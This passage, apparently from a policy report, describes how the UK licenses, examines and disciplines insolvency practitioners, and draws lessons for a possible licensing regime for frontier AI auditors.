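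The Insolvency Service can also demand information from the bodies, from current and former practitioners, and from their employers and colleagues. If they refuse, it can ask a court to order them to comply.

These powers are considerable on paper, but the Insolvency Service expected from the start to use them rarely and to settle most problems by discussion. In its 2021 consultation, *The future of insolvency regulation*, the UK government described its policy as having always been consensual and called the powers to sanction bodies "quite narrow and specific".

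### How a court can sanction a practitioner directly

Until 2015, the Secretary of State could not take away a licence that a recognised body had issued, even if the body was too lenient with the practitioner. The Secretary of State can now ask the High Court or the Court of Session for a "direct sanctions order" against an individual practitioner when this is in the public interest.

The court must find that the practitioner broke the body's rules, professional standards or code of ethics, and that a further ground applies, for example that the practitioner is not a fit and proper person or that creditors lost money as a result. It must also consider whether the body has already dealt with the failure adequately. The court can then end, limit or suspend the licence, attach conditions to the practitioner's work, or order a payment to creditors.

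The payment cannot exceed what the practitioner earns from the case, so a liquidator who charged £30,000 and cost the creditors £200,000 would have to pay them at most £30,000. If the practitioner consents to the sanction, the Secretary of State can direct the body to impose it without going to court.

Under the 2015 guidance, the Insolvency Service might go to court if, for example, a body has failed to act, asked for help or made a procedural mistake it can't correct, or if the problem involves practitioners from several bodies. But the agency called court action an exceptional measure and did not generally intend to seek a different result once a body had finished its disciplinary process. A creditor who thinks a body was too lenient with a practitioner therefore can't count on the agency going to court.

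### When ministers issued licences themselves

For almost thirty years, practitioners could get a licence without going through a professional body, because the 1986 Act also allowed a "competent authority" to license individuals. The Secretary of State could appoint other organisations as competent authorities, but according to the 2012 manual there were none at the time, so applicants went to the Secretary of State. This was the closest British equivalent to the FRONTIER Act's plan for the Under Secretary of Commerce to license IVOs, though it was for individuals rather than organisations.

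The applicant had to pass the same examination as everyone else. Officials then considered whether the applicant was fit and proper, looking at matters such as fraud convictions, record-keeping and undisclosed conflicts of interest. From December 2009, new licences lasted a year and renewed automatically if the holder still met the criteria, a change the government made to comply with an EU directive on barriers to trade in services.

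Before refusing or withdrawing a licence, the Secretary of State had to give the applicant or practitioner written notice with reasons. That person then had 14 days to reply in writing, or 28 days to require a referral to the Insolvency Practitioners Tribunal. The tribunal investigated and reported, and the Secretary of State had to decide the case in line with its report.

The Deregulation Act closed this route on 1 October 2015, with a one-year transition for existing holders. Since then, licences have come only from the recognised bodies or from the responsible government department in Northern Ireland.

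The Insolvency Service announced the change in its 2015 guidance without giving a reason. One likely motive was to reduce the number of regulators. According to the government's 2021 consultation, the Office of Fair Trading had found in 2010 that the regulators were duplicating each other's work, and many practitioners thought the system allowed people to shop around for a convenient regulator. The change also ended an awkward arrangement in which the Insolvency Service supervised the professional bodies while offering an alternative to their licences.

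### Who does what in 2026

The government now licenses nobody in Great Britain, but it has a part in most of the other work, as the table shows.

| Task | Who does it | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The Insolvency Service, which began taking over from the Joint Insolvency Committee in late 2025 | The recognised bodies enforce the standards |
| Examination | The Joint Insolvency Examination Board | The recognised bodies require a pass before they issue a licence |
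| Licences | The three recognised bodies | The Insolvency Service checks that the bodies license suitable people |
| Inspection | Each recognised body, for the practitioners it licenses | The Insolvency Service inspects the bodies and may observe their visits to practitioners |
| Complaints | The Insolvency Service's Complaints Gateway receives and filters them, and the recognised body investigates | The Insolvency Service hears complaints about how a body handled a case |
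| Discipline | Committees of each recognised body, on which lay members make up at least half | A court, if the Secretary of State applies for a direct sanctions order |

The biggest recent change came in late 2025, when the Joint Insolvency Committee stopped setting the profession's standards. It had written the code of ethics and the *Statements of Insolvency Practice*, which set out how practitioners must handle particular tasks. The committee included representatives of each recognised body and the Insolvency Service, and lay members from organisations such as the tax authority and the British Property Federation, which represents landlords. Everyone had to compromise, and the committee took more than five years to agree the code of ethics issued in May 2020.

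The government announced in 2023 that the Secretary of State would take over responsibility for standards. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *IPA statement* (2026) reports that the transfer began in late 2025, and in July 2026 the IPA was still helping to work out the details.

The new arrangement separates the people who write the standards from those who enforce them, as several respondents to the 2021 consultation had wanted. It may also be quicker, which would help in AI auditing, where a test can go out of date within months. The risk is that officials write rules that don't work in practice. The IPA had warned the government that a state monopoly on standards could make them "unworkable".

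### The levy and the bodies that left

The Insolvency Service funds its oversight by charging the bodies a levy for each practitioner they license, and the bodies pass the cost on. The levy was £360 in 2017. It rose from £470 to £610 on 1 January 2025 because oversight had become more expensive, according to the Insolvency Service's *Annual Review of Insolvency Practitioner Regulation 2024* (2025).

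R3's *Confidence in the profession* reports 1,480 authorised practitioners in 2026. At £610 each, they would contribute about £900,000 a year. If 50 licensed AI auditors had to fund an oversight regulator with the same budget, each would pay about £18,000 a year. Supervising a smaller profession should cost less, but probably not by enough to bring each auditor's fee down to £610.

Small numbers have also driven recognised bodies out of the work. In 1986, the government recognised seven:

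- ICAEW;
- ICAS;
- Chartered Accountants Ireland, under an earlier name;
- the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), also under an earlier name;
- the IPA;
- the Law Society of England and Wales;
- the Law Society of Scotland.

The Secretary of State was the eighth regulator, which is probably why the IPA and others describe a fall from eight recognised bodies to three.

The two law societies left first. Recognition ended for the Law Society of Scotland in January 2016, under the *Insolvency Practitioners (Recognised Professional Bodies) (Revocation of Recognition) Order 2015*, and for the Law Society of England and Wales in April. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the English society's regulator, oversaw 124 insolvency practitioners, but the Law Gazette reported that only 21 appeared to be active. The authority's executive director, Crispin Passmore, said that insolvency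 practice was "not integral to the services provided by solicitors" (Solicitors Journal's *SRA ceases regulation of insolvency practitioners*). Ministers were content with the authority's departure, and the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills argued in its *Notice in accordance with section 391N(3) of the Insolvency Act 1986* (2016) that having fewer regulators would benefit creditors through more consistency and perhaps lower costs.

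The IPA took over ACCA's inspections and complaints handling in January 2017 and its licensing in October 2018. ACCA's recognition ended in March 2021, after it told ministers that continuing was not commercially viable, according to the UK government's *Association of Chartered Certified Accountants application to cease*.

Chartered Accountants Ireland had only 47 practitioners at the start of 2024. It too found the work commercially unsustainable (UK government, *Institute of Chartered Accountants in Ireland application to cease*, 2025), and its recognition ended on 1 June 2025. By then, all 43 practitioners who wanted to continue had arranged to move to another body.

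All four bodies left at their own request, so none of the original seven has lost its recognition as a punishment. Their practitioners could move because other bodies were ready to take them. If a new profession had only one recognised body and that body left, licence holders would have nowhere to go. Having two or three bodies would give them an alternative, but those bodies would have to share a small number of fee-payers. Even an established institute that already regulated accountants could not make licensing 47 practitioners financially viable.

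### The 2021 proposal for a single regulator

Ministers had wanted fewer regulators for years, and in 2011 the government called a single regulator its long-term aim but decided to try milder reforms first. These became the regulatory objectives and new sanctions of 2015. Parliament also gave ministers a reserve power to create a single regulator through regulations. According to the explanatory notes to the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*, ministers would use this power only if the other changes failed to improve confidence.

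In December 2021, with the reserve power due to expire the following October, the government declared the system "no longer fit for purpose". It proposed to replace the four bodies then recognised with one government regulator inside the Insolvency Service.

#### The faults that the government alleged

The government's first complaint was that the bodies were inconsistent. Creditor organisations and debt charities had reported in 2019 that different bodies enforced the same rules in different ways. The Insolvency Service had also found that bodies sometimes failed to consider repeated misconduct as a whole, so a practitioner could receive a series of small penalties while the underlying problem continued.

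Complaint handling was also slow. One body had more than 80 cases over a year old, including about 30 over three years old. The Insolvency Service found that the bodies responded to its recommendations, but that the improvements didn't always last.

The government also objected to the structure of the system. The recognised bodies are membership organisations that discipline their own members, and many people outside the profession doubted their impartiality. The bodies also compete for a limited pool of practitioners, who can move to another body if they find their own too strict. The consultation presented partiality as a perception and this competition as a risk, but the bodies do compete. In 2025 the Insolvency Practitioners Association announced that it intended to be the UK's "insolvency regulator of choice".

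The consultation covered other problems, including high fees, abuses in the market for personal debt arrangements and the lack of any regulation of firms.

These faults do not all support the same remedy. A single regulator would remove the competition between bodies and should make decisions more consistent. It might not be faster, since a badly staffed regulator can build up a backlog too. The government also argued that six years of guidance and persuasion had not worked. But it had chosen persuasion as its policy, so the powers to issue directions and fines that Parliament provided in 2015 had hardly been tested.

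#### Why the government wanted to do the job itself

The reserve power allowed ministers to set up a new independent body or appoint an existing one, and the government rejected both. It thought a new body would cost too much for a profession of about 1,570 people. Accountancy and law have independent regulators of this kind, but those professions are much larger. Appointing one of the four recognised bodies would leave a membership organisation in charge of its own members.

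The remaining option was a government regulator, which would need a new Act of Parliament. The regulator would be a statutory office-holder with power to license, inspect and discipline practitioners and to set their standards. It could delegate some of this work to other organisations. Practitioners and firms would pay its running costs.

### The replies and the 2023 decision

The government received 102 responses to *The future of insolvency regulation* and published its decision in September 2023. Most respondents supported a single regulator in principle. Creditor organisations and debt advisers were especially keen, and the Association of British Credit Unions expected it to bring "much needed uniformity". The British Property Federation thought the statutory objectives were sound but that the existing framework could not deliver them.

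The profession was more divided. According to the government, most of the recognised bodies and about half of the practitioners and firms strongly opposed the principle of a single regulator. They argued that the faults did not justify such a large change and that it would drive away experienced staff. The Insolvency Lawyers Association thought the bodies and the Insolvency Service could fix the problems by working together. Chartered Accountants Ireland supported a single regulator in principle but worried about a gap in supervision while the government set it up. R3 also gave cautious support, although only 25% of its members had told it they favoured an independent single regulator. It warned that an under-resourced regulator could reduce confidence.

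The plan to put the regulator inside the Insolvency Service was much less popular. All the recognised bodies opposed it, as did Citizens Advice and several creditor organisations. The Insolvency Service employs the Official Receivers, who handle insolvencies themselves, so it would be regulating people who do the same work as its own staff. It would also write the standards and punish those who broke them. UK Finance, which represents banks, added that the tax authority is often a major creditor, so a government regulator might have to discipline a liquidator whose decision had cost the government money or benefited it.

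UK Finance and the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers preferred a public regulator independent of ministers. This would have avoided most of the conflicts, but the government had already judged it too expensive.

The government dropped its plan. It accepted that a regulator inside the Insolvency Service could create new conflicts of interest, and that losing the bodies' expertise could temporarily weaken supervision. It looked again at independent models but decided that setting one up could be disruptive, and chose to work with the existing bodies. It still saw "strong arguments" for a single regulator and promised to legislate for a new reserve power "when Parliamentary time allows". It also promised a public register of practitioners, regulation of firms and government control of standards.

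The objections to a government regulator are weaker for AI auditing, because no government agency would compete with the auditors for liquidations or be waiting for a payout. But a similar conflict could arise if the AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, also licensed the private evaluators who do the same work. Cost would be a bigger problem, because the government doubted that even about 1,570 insolvency practitioners could fund an independent regulator, and AI auditing will have far fewer people to share the cost for some time.

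### The dispute in 2026

The government has carried out part of the 2023 package. It has strengthened the insurance-like bonds that practitioners must hold against fraud, and the transfer of standard-setting is under way. Progress on the rest has been slow. In its *Annual Plan 2025 to 2026*, the Insolvency Service was still "working towards" the reforms, nearly two years after ministers announced them.

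The IPA now argues for a single regulator. In its July 2026 statement, it describes its support as consistent and unequivocal, and considers even three bodies too many. This is hard to reconcile with the government's 2023 account, in which most of the four bodies opposed the principle of a single regulator and only Chartered Accountants Ireland was named as a supporter. The IPA may have objected mainly to the version that ministers proposed.

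The three bodies are hard to compare. In the official figures for 2025, ICAEW issued 13 "regulatory orders" and the IPA issued none. This doesn't necessarily mean the IPA is more lenient, because it explains that it deals with similar cases through a disciplinary committee and records them under another name. If the bodies don't count their decisions in the same way, the Insolvency Service will struggle to tell whether they treat practitioners alike. It could address this without a new Act by requiring the bodies to report in a common format, and it has made better understanding their different approaches a priority for 2026.

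The IPA could also gain from a single regulator. It is the only recognised body that deals solely with insolvency, so it would be an obvious candidate to run the regulator or supply its staff, although in 2021 the government ruled out using an existing body.

Some of the pressure for change may have eased. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Confidence in the Regime* (2026) summarises an Insolvency Service study which found that confidence in the insolvency system had increased. The IPA does not expect a single regulator soon, because Parliament would have to legislate for it. But the number of regulators could keep falling without any decision by ministers. Chartered Accountants Ireland had 47 practitioners at the start of 2024, shortly before it concluded that it could not afford to continue as a regulator. ICAS had only 77 at the start of 2025.

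## The examination and experience a licence requires, and whether AI auditors could meet such a test

All three recognised bodies require the same examination, so an applicant who fails it can't turn to a more lenient body. The bodies also ask for experience, references and a clean record, and practitioners must continue training while they hold a licence. Anyone designing a licence for AI auditors would have to decide which of these requirements to copy.

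### How an applicant qualifies

Imagine that Ruth, a manager at a small insolvency firm, does most of the work on the furniture maker's liquidation. She finds a buyer for the saws, takes the timber supplier's calls and drafts the reports. Ruth has no licence, so her boss is the liquidator and signs the reports. After six years of doing this work, she wants a licence of her own.

#### The examination

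Candidates enter the Joint Insolvency Examination through a recognised body. The Joint Insolvency Examination Board's rules don't require them to have worked in insolvency (JIEB, 2019). However, the IPA recommends at least three years' practical experience first and describes the papers as "particularly testing" (*Joint Insolvency Examination (JIE)*).

The JIEB examination takes place once a year, usually in November. Since 2018 it has had two papers, one on corporate and one on personal insolvency. A full licence requires both papers, while a partial licence requires only one. Candidates have three hours for each paper, plus half an hour of reading time. Under the 2019 rules, each paper has four compulsory questions, one of them worth 40% of the marks. Candidates may bring one book, the *Butterworths Insolvency Law Handbook*, which they may highlight but not annotate.

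JIEB's *Syllabus for the Examination 2026* (2026) sets 29 learning outcomes, from deciding whether to accept a client to dealing with any money left after the creditors have had their share. Candidates must be able to take control of a company's assets, keep the business running or close it, investigate misconduct and rank the creditors' claims. They need only a basic knowledge of tax and accountancy, and no detailed knowledge of industry-specific law. Questions are based on the law in force on 30 April of the examination year, and candidates can choose papers on English or Scottish law.

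The exam questions resemble real cases. In one from November 2025, a liquidator had very little money but a promising legal claim. Candidates had to list the liquidator's powers, explain how to check whether the defendants could pay, compare ways of funding the case and calculate what would remain after costs. They then had to decide whether to accept a settlement. The examiner thought the liquidator should accept, because the settlement would bring in about as much as winning in court without the risk of losing. Another question was about a practitioner who had to retire through ill health with 80 cases still open.

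Examiners give points for each correct element in an answer. Under the 2019 rules, they could also award up to 17% of the marks for its overall quality. In JIEB's *Senior Moderator's Remarks* (2026), the official who reviews the marking complains about candidates who write everything they know on a topic and hope some of it scores. A few also wrote things that "might be considered as dangerous". Such answers lose marks because they make examiners doubt the candidate's competence.

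Many candidates fail the Joint Insolvency Examination. In 2025, 172 candidates sat one or both papers. Half of those who took the English corporate paper passed, the best result for some years, but only 39% passed the English personal paper. The pass rate was 60% on each Scottish paper, though only about five people took the personal one. The year before, 85 out of 172 candidates did not pass any paper, according to JIEB's *Joint Insolvency Examination* (2025). Of the 37 who attempted both papers in one sitting, ten passed both.

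The Senior Moderator could not say exactly why results on the English personal paper had declined since 2018, but suspected that candidates were getting too little practical experience. Fewer than 20 specialist organisations now handle over 90% of individual voluntary arrangements, a common type of formal debt deal, so many candidates seem to attempt the paper without having done much personal insolvency work. Candidates in AI auditing could lack experience from the start, since only a handful of organisations carry out such audits.

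#### The experience and the references

After passing both papers, Ruth has to show that she has experience running cases. The IPA's *Application for Licence to act as an Insolvency Practitioner* requires more than 600 hours of "higher experience" in the past five years. This means managing and supervising cases on behalf of a licensed practitioner, so clerical work wouldn't count. The IPA may accept advisory or regulatory work at an equivalent level.

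ICAEW's rules are slightly different. Its *Insolvency Licensing Regulations and Guidance Notes* (2023) require 600 hours of insolvency experience over three years, with at least 150 hours in each year. Up to half can come from related work, such as rescuing struggling companies or assessing borrowers' solvency for a bank.

Six hundred hours is about 17 weeks at 35 hours a week, and Ruth reached that total years ago. For someone in a busy firm, the examination is a much bigger obstacle than the hours.

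If Ruth applies to the IPA, a licensed practitioner must certify in writing that her work was at the required level. A practitioner must also confirm that she can do the job unsupervised. The same person may do both, and in Ruth's case it would probably be her boss.

#### The fit-and-proper test and yearly training

The recognised body then looks at Ruth's past. Under the IPA's *Insolvency Practitioner Licence Criteria* (2022), a committee considers whether an applicant has gone bankrupt, run a business that closed without paying its creditors, lost a job through misconduct or had a licence application refused elsewhere. It also considers criminal convictions, apart from minor motoring offences. None of these automatically disqualifies an applicant. The committee relies largely on what applicants disclose, but it can make its own enquiries, and a practitioner who gave false information can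 lose the licence later.

Once she has her licence, Ruth must complete at least 25 hours of structured training a year. She can attend or give lectures, go to conferences or take courses. The IPA expects no more than three quarters of the minimum to be distance learning. She must keep evidence of her training, but she never has to sit the examination again.

#### Why one test is not enough

The examination shows that Ruth can apply the law to unfamiliar facts, but not how she behaves when a director shouts at her or a buyer offers her a favour. Her boss has seen that and can describe it in the reference. But her boss may want a second licence holder in the firm, which is a reason to be generous. JIEB's examiners have no such interest, so their marks provide a check on the reference.

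It would be risky to license AI auditors on experience or an examination alone. If only experience were required, colleagues and employers would be the only judges of an applicant's competence. An examination alone would admit people who had never had to tell a client that its safety tests were inadequate.

### How the required hours fell

Until 2015, people could apply for a licence directly to the Secretary of State. The government's rules for these applicants required far more experience than the recognised bodies do today.

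*The Insolvency Practitioners Regulations 2005* required new applicants to pass the Joint Insolvency Examination or hold an equivalent foreign qualification. Applicants also had to have either handled at least 30 cases as the appointed office-holder in the past ten years or done 7,000 hours of insolvency work, including at least 1,400 in the last two years.

Applicants who relied on hours also had to prove that some of their work was senior. They could do so with five cases as office-holder in the past five years, with 1,000 hours spent managing or supervising cases or acting as office-holder, or with a mixture such as two cases and 600 hours.

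*The Provision of Services (Insolvency Practitioners) Regulations 2009* cut the general requirement from 7,000 hours to 2,000, or from more than four years of full-time work to about fifteen months, but did not change the test of seniority. Under the same regulations, a practitioner normally needed 150 hours of relevant work and 36 hours of training to renew a licence each year.

| Rules | Who they applied to | Insolvency work | Senior work |
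|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 regulations | Applicants to the government | 7,000 hours, or 30 cases | 1,000 hours, five cases or a mixture, for those relying on hours |
| 2009 regulations | Applicants to the government | 2,000 hours, or 30 cases | No change |
| ICAEW, 2023 | Applicants to ICAEW | 600 hours over three years | No separate figure |
| IPA, current | Applicants to the IPA | No separate figure | More than 600 hours in five years |

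The figures are policy choices, not measures of how long it takes to become competent. But the 2009 change kept the required hours of running cases and cut the required hours of working on them in any capacity. Giving priority to experience of running cases is sensible for a young occupation. Nobody could show 7,000 hours of frontier AI auditing, but some auditors might soon have a few hundred hours of leading assessments.

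### What a frontier auditor would need to know

The AI assurance professionals interviewed by Groves and colleagues agreed that their work requires knowledge in three areas: technology, law and policy, and risk management. They disagreed on how much of each an auditor needs. They also doubted that one person could master all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a generalist who knew a little of everything.

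According to the UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute, every AI auditor should also understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the relevant sector, and should be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society.

These studies cover AI assurance in general, so their lists would also fit someone who checks a bank's loan software. A frontier auditor faces further questions, such as whether a model could help with a biological attack. The table sets out what a frontier syllabus might contain. The last column is a matter of judgement, because the field has not agreed on a syllabus.

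| Subject | A task the auditor might face | Settled enough to examine? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit practice | Choose which release records to check, and keep notes that another auditor can follow | Yes, because auditors in other fields already learn this |
| Law and developers' frameworks | Decide whether a missed test is a material departure from the framework | Yes, with a cut-off date for changes in the law |
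| Statistics | Decide whether a test was large enough to support the developer's claim | Yes |
| Information security | Judge whether an intruder could copy the model | Mostly |
| Model evaluation | Check whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability | Partly, because the principles last longer than the techniques |
| Specialist risks, such as biology | Judge whether a model's advice would really help an attacker | Partly, in separate papers for specialists |
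| Adequacy of safeguards | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Only the reasoning, because experts disagree about the answers |

Some of these subjects have answers that an examiner can mark right or wrong. Suppose a developer sends its model 50 dangerous requests, the model refuses them all, and the developer says that the model "almost never" complies. A candidate with basic statistics would know that, even if those 50 were a fair sample, the model could still be complying with up to about 6% of such requests, which would mean many dangerous answers with thousands of users trying.

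A compliance question could look much like one from the insolvency papers. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for biological misuse before every release. According to its records, it tested a model on 3 March, trained it further until 20 March, obtained an executive's signature on 1 April and released the model the next day. Candidates would have to say whether the developer kept its promise and what the auditor should ask for next. Examiners could write a mark scheme that rewards candidates for noticing that the developer changed the model after testing it, and for asking whether anyone had tested the final version.

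An adequacy question is much harder to mark. Suppose the same developer argues that its model is safe to release because it refuses most requests about pathogens and the company bans users who keep trying. One expert might accept that, while another might want proof that the refusals hold up against a determined chemist. Insolvency examiners also test judgement, but in the settlement offer question the candidate could compare two sums of money. An AI examiner could give marks for spotting missing evidence and considering objections, but could not fairly fail someone for their conclusion when the field has not agreed on the right one.

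Licensing could therefore start with compliance audits and add adequacy assessments once the field has better standards, though the most consequential judgements would then stay unlicensed the longest.

The breadth of the subject is a smaller problem than it looks. Insolvency practitioners aren't expert in everything either, and their syllabus expects them to recognise when a client needs outside legal help. A lead AI auditor could pass a core exam paper and one specialist paper, and bring in colleagues for the rest. Groves and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, a certificate with separate "tracks".

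### What existing certificates and standards cover

People who want to show that they can audit AI already have several certificates available. The UK government's roadmap mentions the AI governance certificate from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, as well as training in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. It found that these may teach some of the right skills, but that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge. There was also no clear route into AI auditing. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical content.

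The closest thing to an agreed rule on auditors' competence is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2025. It applies to organisations that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) explains that it covers the skills these organisations need, their independence, confidentiality and procedures. It also gives accreditors a basis for deciding which of them are fit to issue certificates. Like the interviewees in *Going pro?*, ICAEW says that one person is unlikely to have all the necessary skills.

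But the standard covers only audits of AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI responsibly. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, warned that people sometimes assume it applies to "any and all AI audit and assurance activities". An auditor who is competent to check a management system can establish that a developer has a procedure for testing dangerous abilities, but may not be able to judge whether the tests are any good or whether the model is safe enough to release.

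ISO/IEC 42006 would therefore be a useful source for the governance and compliance part of a licence, but it would not supply the exam papers on model evaluation or the adequacy of safeguards.

### Where auditors could get their experience

Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence", so its auditors won't need a minimum number of hours of experience. A British licence on the insolvency model would have to set a minimum, which would depend on how much audit work was available.

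As a rough illustration, suppose five developers each commission one audit a year, and each audit takes 4,000 hours, including 1,000 spent managing and supervising the work. That makes 5,000 hours of senior work a year, enough to qualify eight new people at 600 hours each, but only if the existing auditors did none of it. In practice they would do most of it. A few firms would also control access to the work, so they could decide who got the chance to qualify.

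To license more people, the rules would have to count other kinds of work. Insolvency licensing offers good precedents for including government service. *The Insolvency Practitioners Regulations 1990* (1990) counted time spent working for the Insolvency Service towards the required hours. ICAEW goes further and lets work for a recognised body or the Insolvency Service, such as investigating complaints or inspecting practitioners, make up all of a person's three years' experience. The person must also have spent at least two of the past five years on work that requires a licence.

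By analogy, time spent testing frontier models at the AI Security Institute should count. But auditors do more than test models, and someone who has spent three years measuring models' hacking skills may never have checked whether a company followed its own rules. It would make sense to count this experience fully towards a licence for model evaluation but only partly towards one for compliance audits.

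It is harder to decide whether work inside AI companies should count towards a licence. A person who has run safety tests at a developer probably knows more about how such tests go wrong than most outside auditors. Groves and colleagues note that internal teams have the deepest knowledge of their own systems, while outsiders are more independent. Refusing to count this experience would exclude a large share of the people who understand frontier models, but counting all of it would let someone qualify without ever having questioned a company other than their employer.

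ICAEW's limit on related work offers a reasonable compromise. An applicant could count up to 300 hours of testing at a developer, and would have to gain the other 300 on supervised outside assessments. The outside work is the more important half, because it teaches a former insider to keep asking after a client says no. Separate rules would still have to cover any shares the applicant held in the former employer.

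### Who would sign for the first auditors

Ruth needs a letter from a licensed practitioner, but when a new AI licence began, there would be no licensed auditor to write one.

Licensing was easier to start in insolvency because the profession existed long before the licence. The IPA began in 1961 as a discussion group for accountants who specialised in insolvency, and took its present name in 1973. By the time Parliament required a licence, experienced practitioners had known one another's work for years.

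Under the 1990 regulations, which replaced those of 1986, someone who already held a government licence could get another without passing the examination. The only condition was to have taken at least one appointment, or done 500 hours of senior work, in the past three years. The government also required academic qualifications but excused anyone born on or before 15 December 1951, who would have been at least 35 by mid-December 1986. This exemption looks like a concession to people who had built their careers before the licence existed. The regulations covered only licences from the government, so they are indirect evidence about how the professional bodies treated their own established members.

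The rules were less generous to new applicants. They could offer 30 cases from the past ten years instead of the required hours, and in 1990 that period included years when anyone could act as a liquidator. But however many cases they had handled, they still had to show that they knew the law by passing the examination or holding an equivalent foreign qualification.

New Zealand's licensing regime for insolvency practitioners began on 1 September 2020, according to Dentons' *Insolvency Practitioners Regulation Act 2019 implementation of the licensing regime*. Practitioners had until the end of December to apply to an accredited body, which then had at least eight months to decide. Those left without a licence could take no new insolvency appointments, but had a year to finish the insolvent liquidations they were already handling. A similar rule would let lead AI auditors whose applications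 failed finish audits already under way.

Both countries could build on a pool of experienced practitioners, which frontier auditing lacks. It is hard to imagine an AI auditor with 30 completed cases. Existing practitioners could vouch for one another, but there are so few that many would be vouching for colleagues, former colleagues or competitors.

A temporary panel would probably work better. The oversight regulator could appoint people from related fields, such as an experienced financial auditor, a security specialist and a statistician, along with someone who has tested frontier models for a government. The panel would interview applicants and review their previous work. Successful applicants would get a provisional licence for two or three years and have to pass the examination before it expired. After that they could vouch for the next group of applicants, and the panel could close.

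Much of an applicant's best work may be confidential, so under this plan the panel might have to rely on references from the developers the applicant had assessed. A glowing reference could mean that the auditor was excellent or just easy to please. The panel could deal with this by giving every applicant the same fictional case file and asking for a written assessment, which would also be a good trial run for the examination.

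The other weak point is a shortage of examiners. To examine 172 candidates, JIEB relies on examiners and moderators for four papers, teams of markers, and administrative staff at ICAEW. An examination for AI auditors might attract 30 candidates, and the people best able to write and mark it would be the ones who should be taking it or carrying out audits.

### What the UK government has done so far

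In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered improving AI assurance by certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It thought the first option had the most potential in the near term. This option is closer to the insolvency model than to the American bills that license organisations.

Its objections to certifying processes would also apply to a badly designed examination. A certificate for a process is static, so firms would find it harder to change their methods as the field improved. It could also imply a consensus on best practice "where it does not exist".

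This partly explains why the government thought a regulated professional standard might be premature. But it suggested auditing as a good place to start certifying professionals, because auditing is more mature than the rest of AI assurance. It cited the UK Cyber Security Council as an example, which has written a standard of competence for cybersecurity professionals and helps them develop in different specialisms.

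The promised consortium took nine months to get going and launched in June 2026. techUK, the technology trade association, leads its industry advisory group. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the founding members, which include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Emma McGuigan of BCS is the chair.

The consortium has five strands of work, each with something to deliver in its first year:

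- a framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration;
- a list of the information that assurance providers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
- recommendations on how to build the profession, including whether to certify or register its members.

BCS calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. techUK's *One year on* (September 2026) described the code, the skills framework and the list of information needs as still in progress. The field had no agreed competencies and no professional body to uphold standards. This is unsurprising a few months into the consortium's first year, but it means nobody could yet write an official syllabus.

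The consortium's results may also be too general for frontier auditing. It serves a British industry of about 12,500 people, most of whom will never examine a frontier developer, and its founding members include neither a frontier developer nor the AI Security Institute. A skills framework that suits people who check recruitment software could be a good basis for a core exam paper, but someone else would have to write the specialist papers.

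techUK points out that without common benchmarks and metrics, it is difficult to verify assurance providers' claims or compare them. Examiners would have the same difficulty with candidates' answers. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, may help. It leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make assurance more scientific.

### Whether an examination could keep up

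Insolvency candidates who sat the papers in November 2026 had to know the law as it stood on 30 April. They will get their results in early March 2027, more than ten months after that date. Insolvency law rarely changes much in ten months, but a frontier AI developer might release several models in that time, and a test that was demanding in April could be too easy by the following March.

Critics of an AI examination can therefore argue that it would reward people for learning last year's methods. It could also make audits worse if newly licensed auditors kept to the techniques they had been examined on. Some professionals in *Going pro?* felt that standards already limit what assurance can find. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and may not make practice consistent enough to improve it.

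The case for an examination is that much of an auditor's knowledge lasts. An auditor in 2030 will still need to know how to choose a sample, follow a claim back to the evidence, notice a conflict of interest and write a clear report of what went wrong. Some interviewees thought that people who had learned assurance in finance or cybersecurity were best placed to apply it to AI. One described working with data scientists from finance whose methods for checking financial models proved useful for AI in other fields.

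An open-book format can also reduce the problem. Insolvency candidates can consult the law during the exam and earn little credit for copying it out. Examiners of AI auditors could likewise give candidates a description of a new testing method and ask them to find its weaknesses, a task in which having memorised last year's benchmarks would help very little.

The insolvency model is too relaxed for the methods that do change. Twenty-five hours of training a year is between three and four working days, and a practitioner can complete it without taking a test. There is some evidence that people miss important changes even in insolvency, which changes more slowly. One question in the November 2025 corporate paper covered the 2021 rules on selling an insolvent company's business to people connected with it, and many candidates seemed not to know them. These candidates had no licence yet, but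 they had spent months preparing for an examination on this kind of law.

The renewal rules of 2009 are a better starting point, because they required recent practice as well as training. Professional bodies could require AI auditors to show each year that they had worked on a real assessment, and to take a short test on new methods. A pass in the core paper could last for a career, as it does for Ruth. A specialist qualification, such as one in judging safeguards against biological misuse, could expire after two years unless the auditor passed an up-to-date paper.

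## How licensed insolvency practitioners are inspected and disciplined

Once Ruth has her licence, her recognised body checks her work mainly by inspecting some of her cases every few years and investigating complaints about her.

### A monitoring visit from start to finish

Each body uses a risk assessment to decide whom to visit and how soon. The Insolvency Practitioners Association (2025) says it considers the number and type of a practitioner's cases, the practitioner's record, the firm's procedures, any complaints and other intelligence. ICAEW leaves at most six years between visits, according to its *Insolvency Monitoring Results 2024* (2025).

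Most visits are routine. A body makes a targeted visit if it has received specific information about a practitioner, if a committee ordered one after an earlier visit, or if several people have complained about the same area of practice.

An inspector who visited Ruth three years after she qualified, when she had 60 open cases, would not be able to read them all. In 2024 ICAEW examined 460 appointments in 153 reviews, about three per review. If the inspector picked three of Ruth's files and one was a liquidation like the furniture maker's, the inspector could check whether she had the saws valued before selling them, whether she looked into the cheap sale of the lathe, and whether she had authority for the fees she took. ICAEW's inspectors found failings of this kind in 2024, including poor investigations and fees taken without authority.

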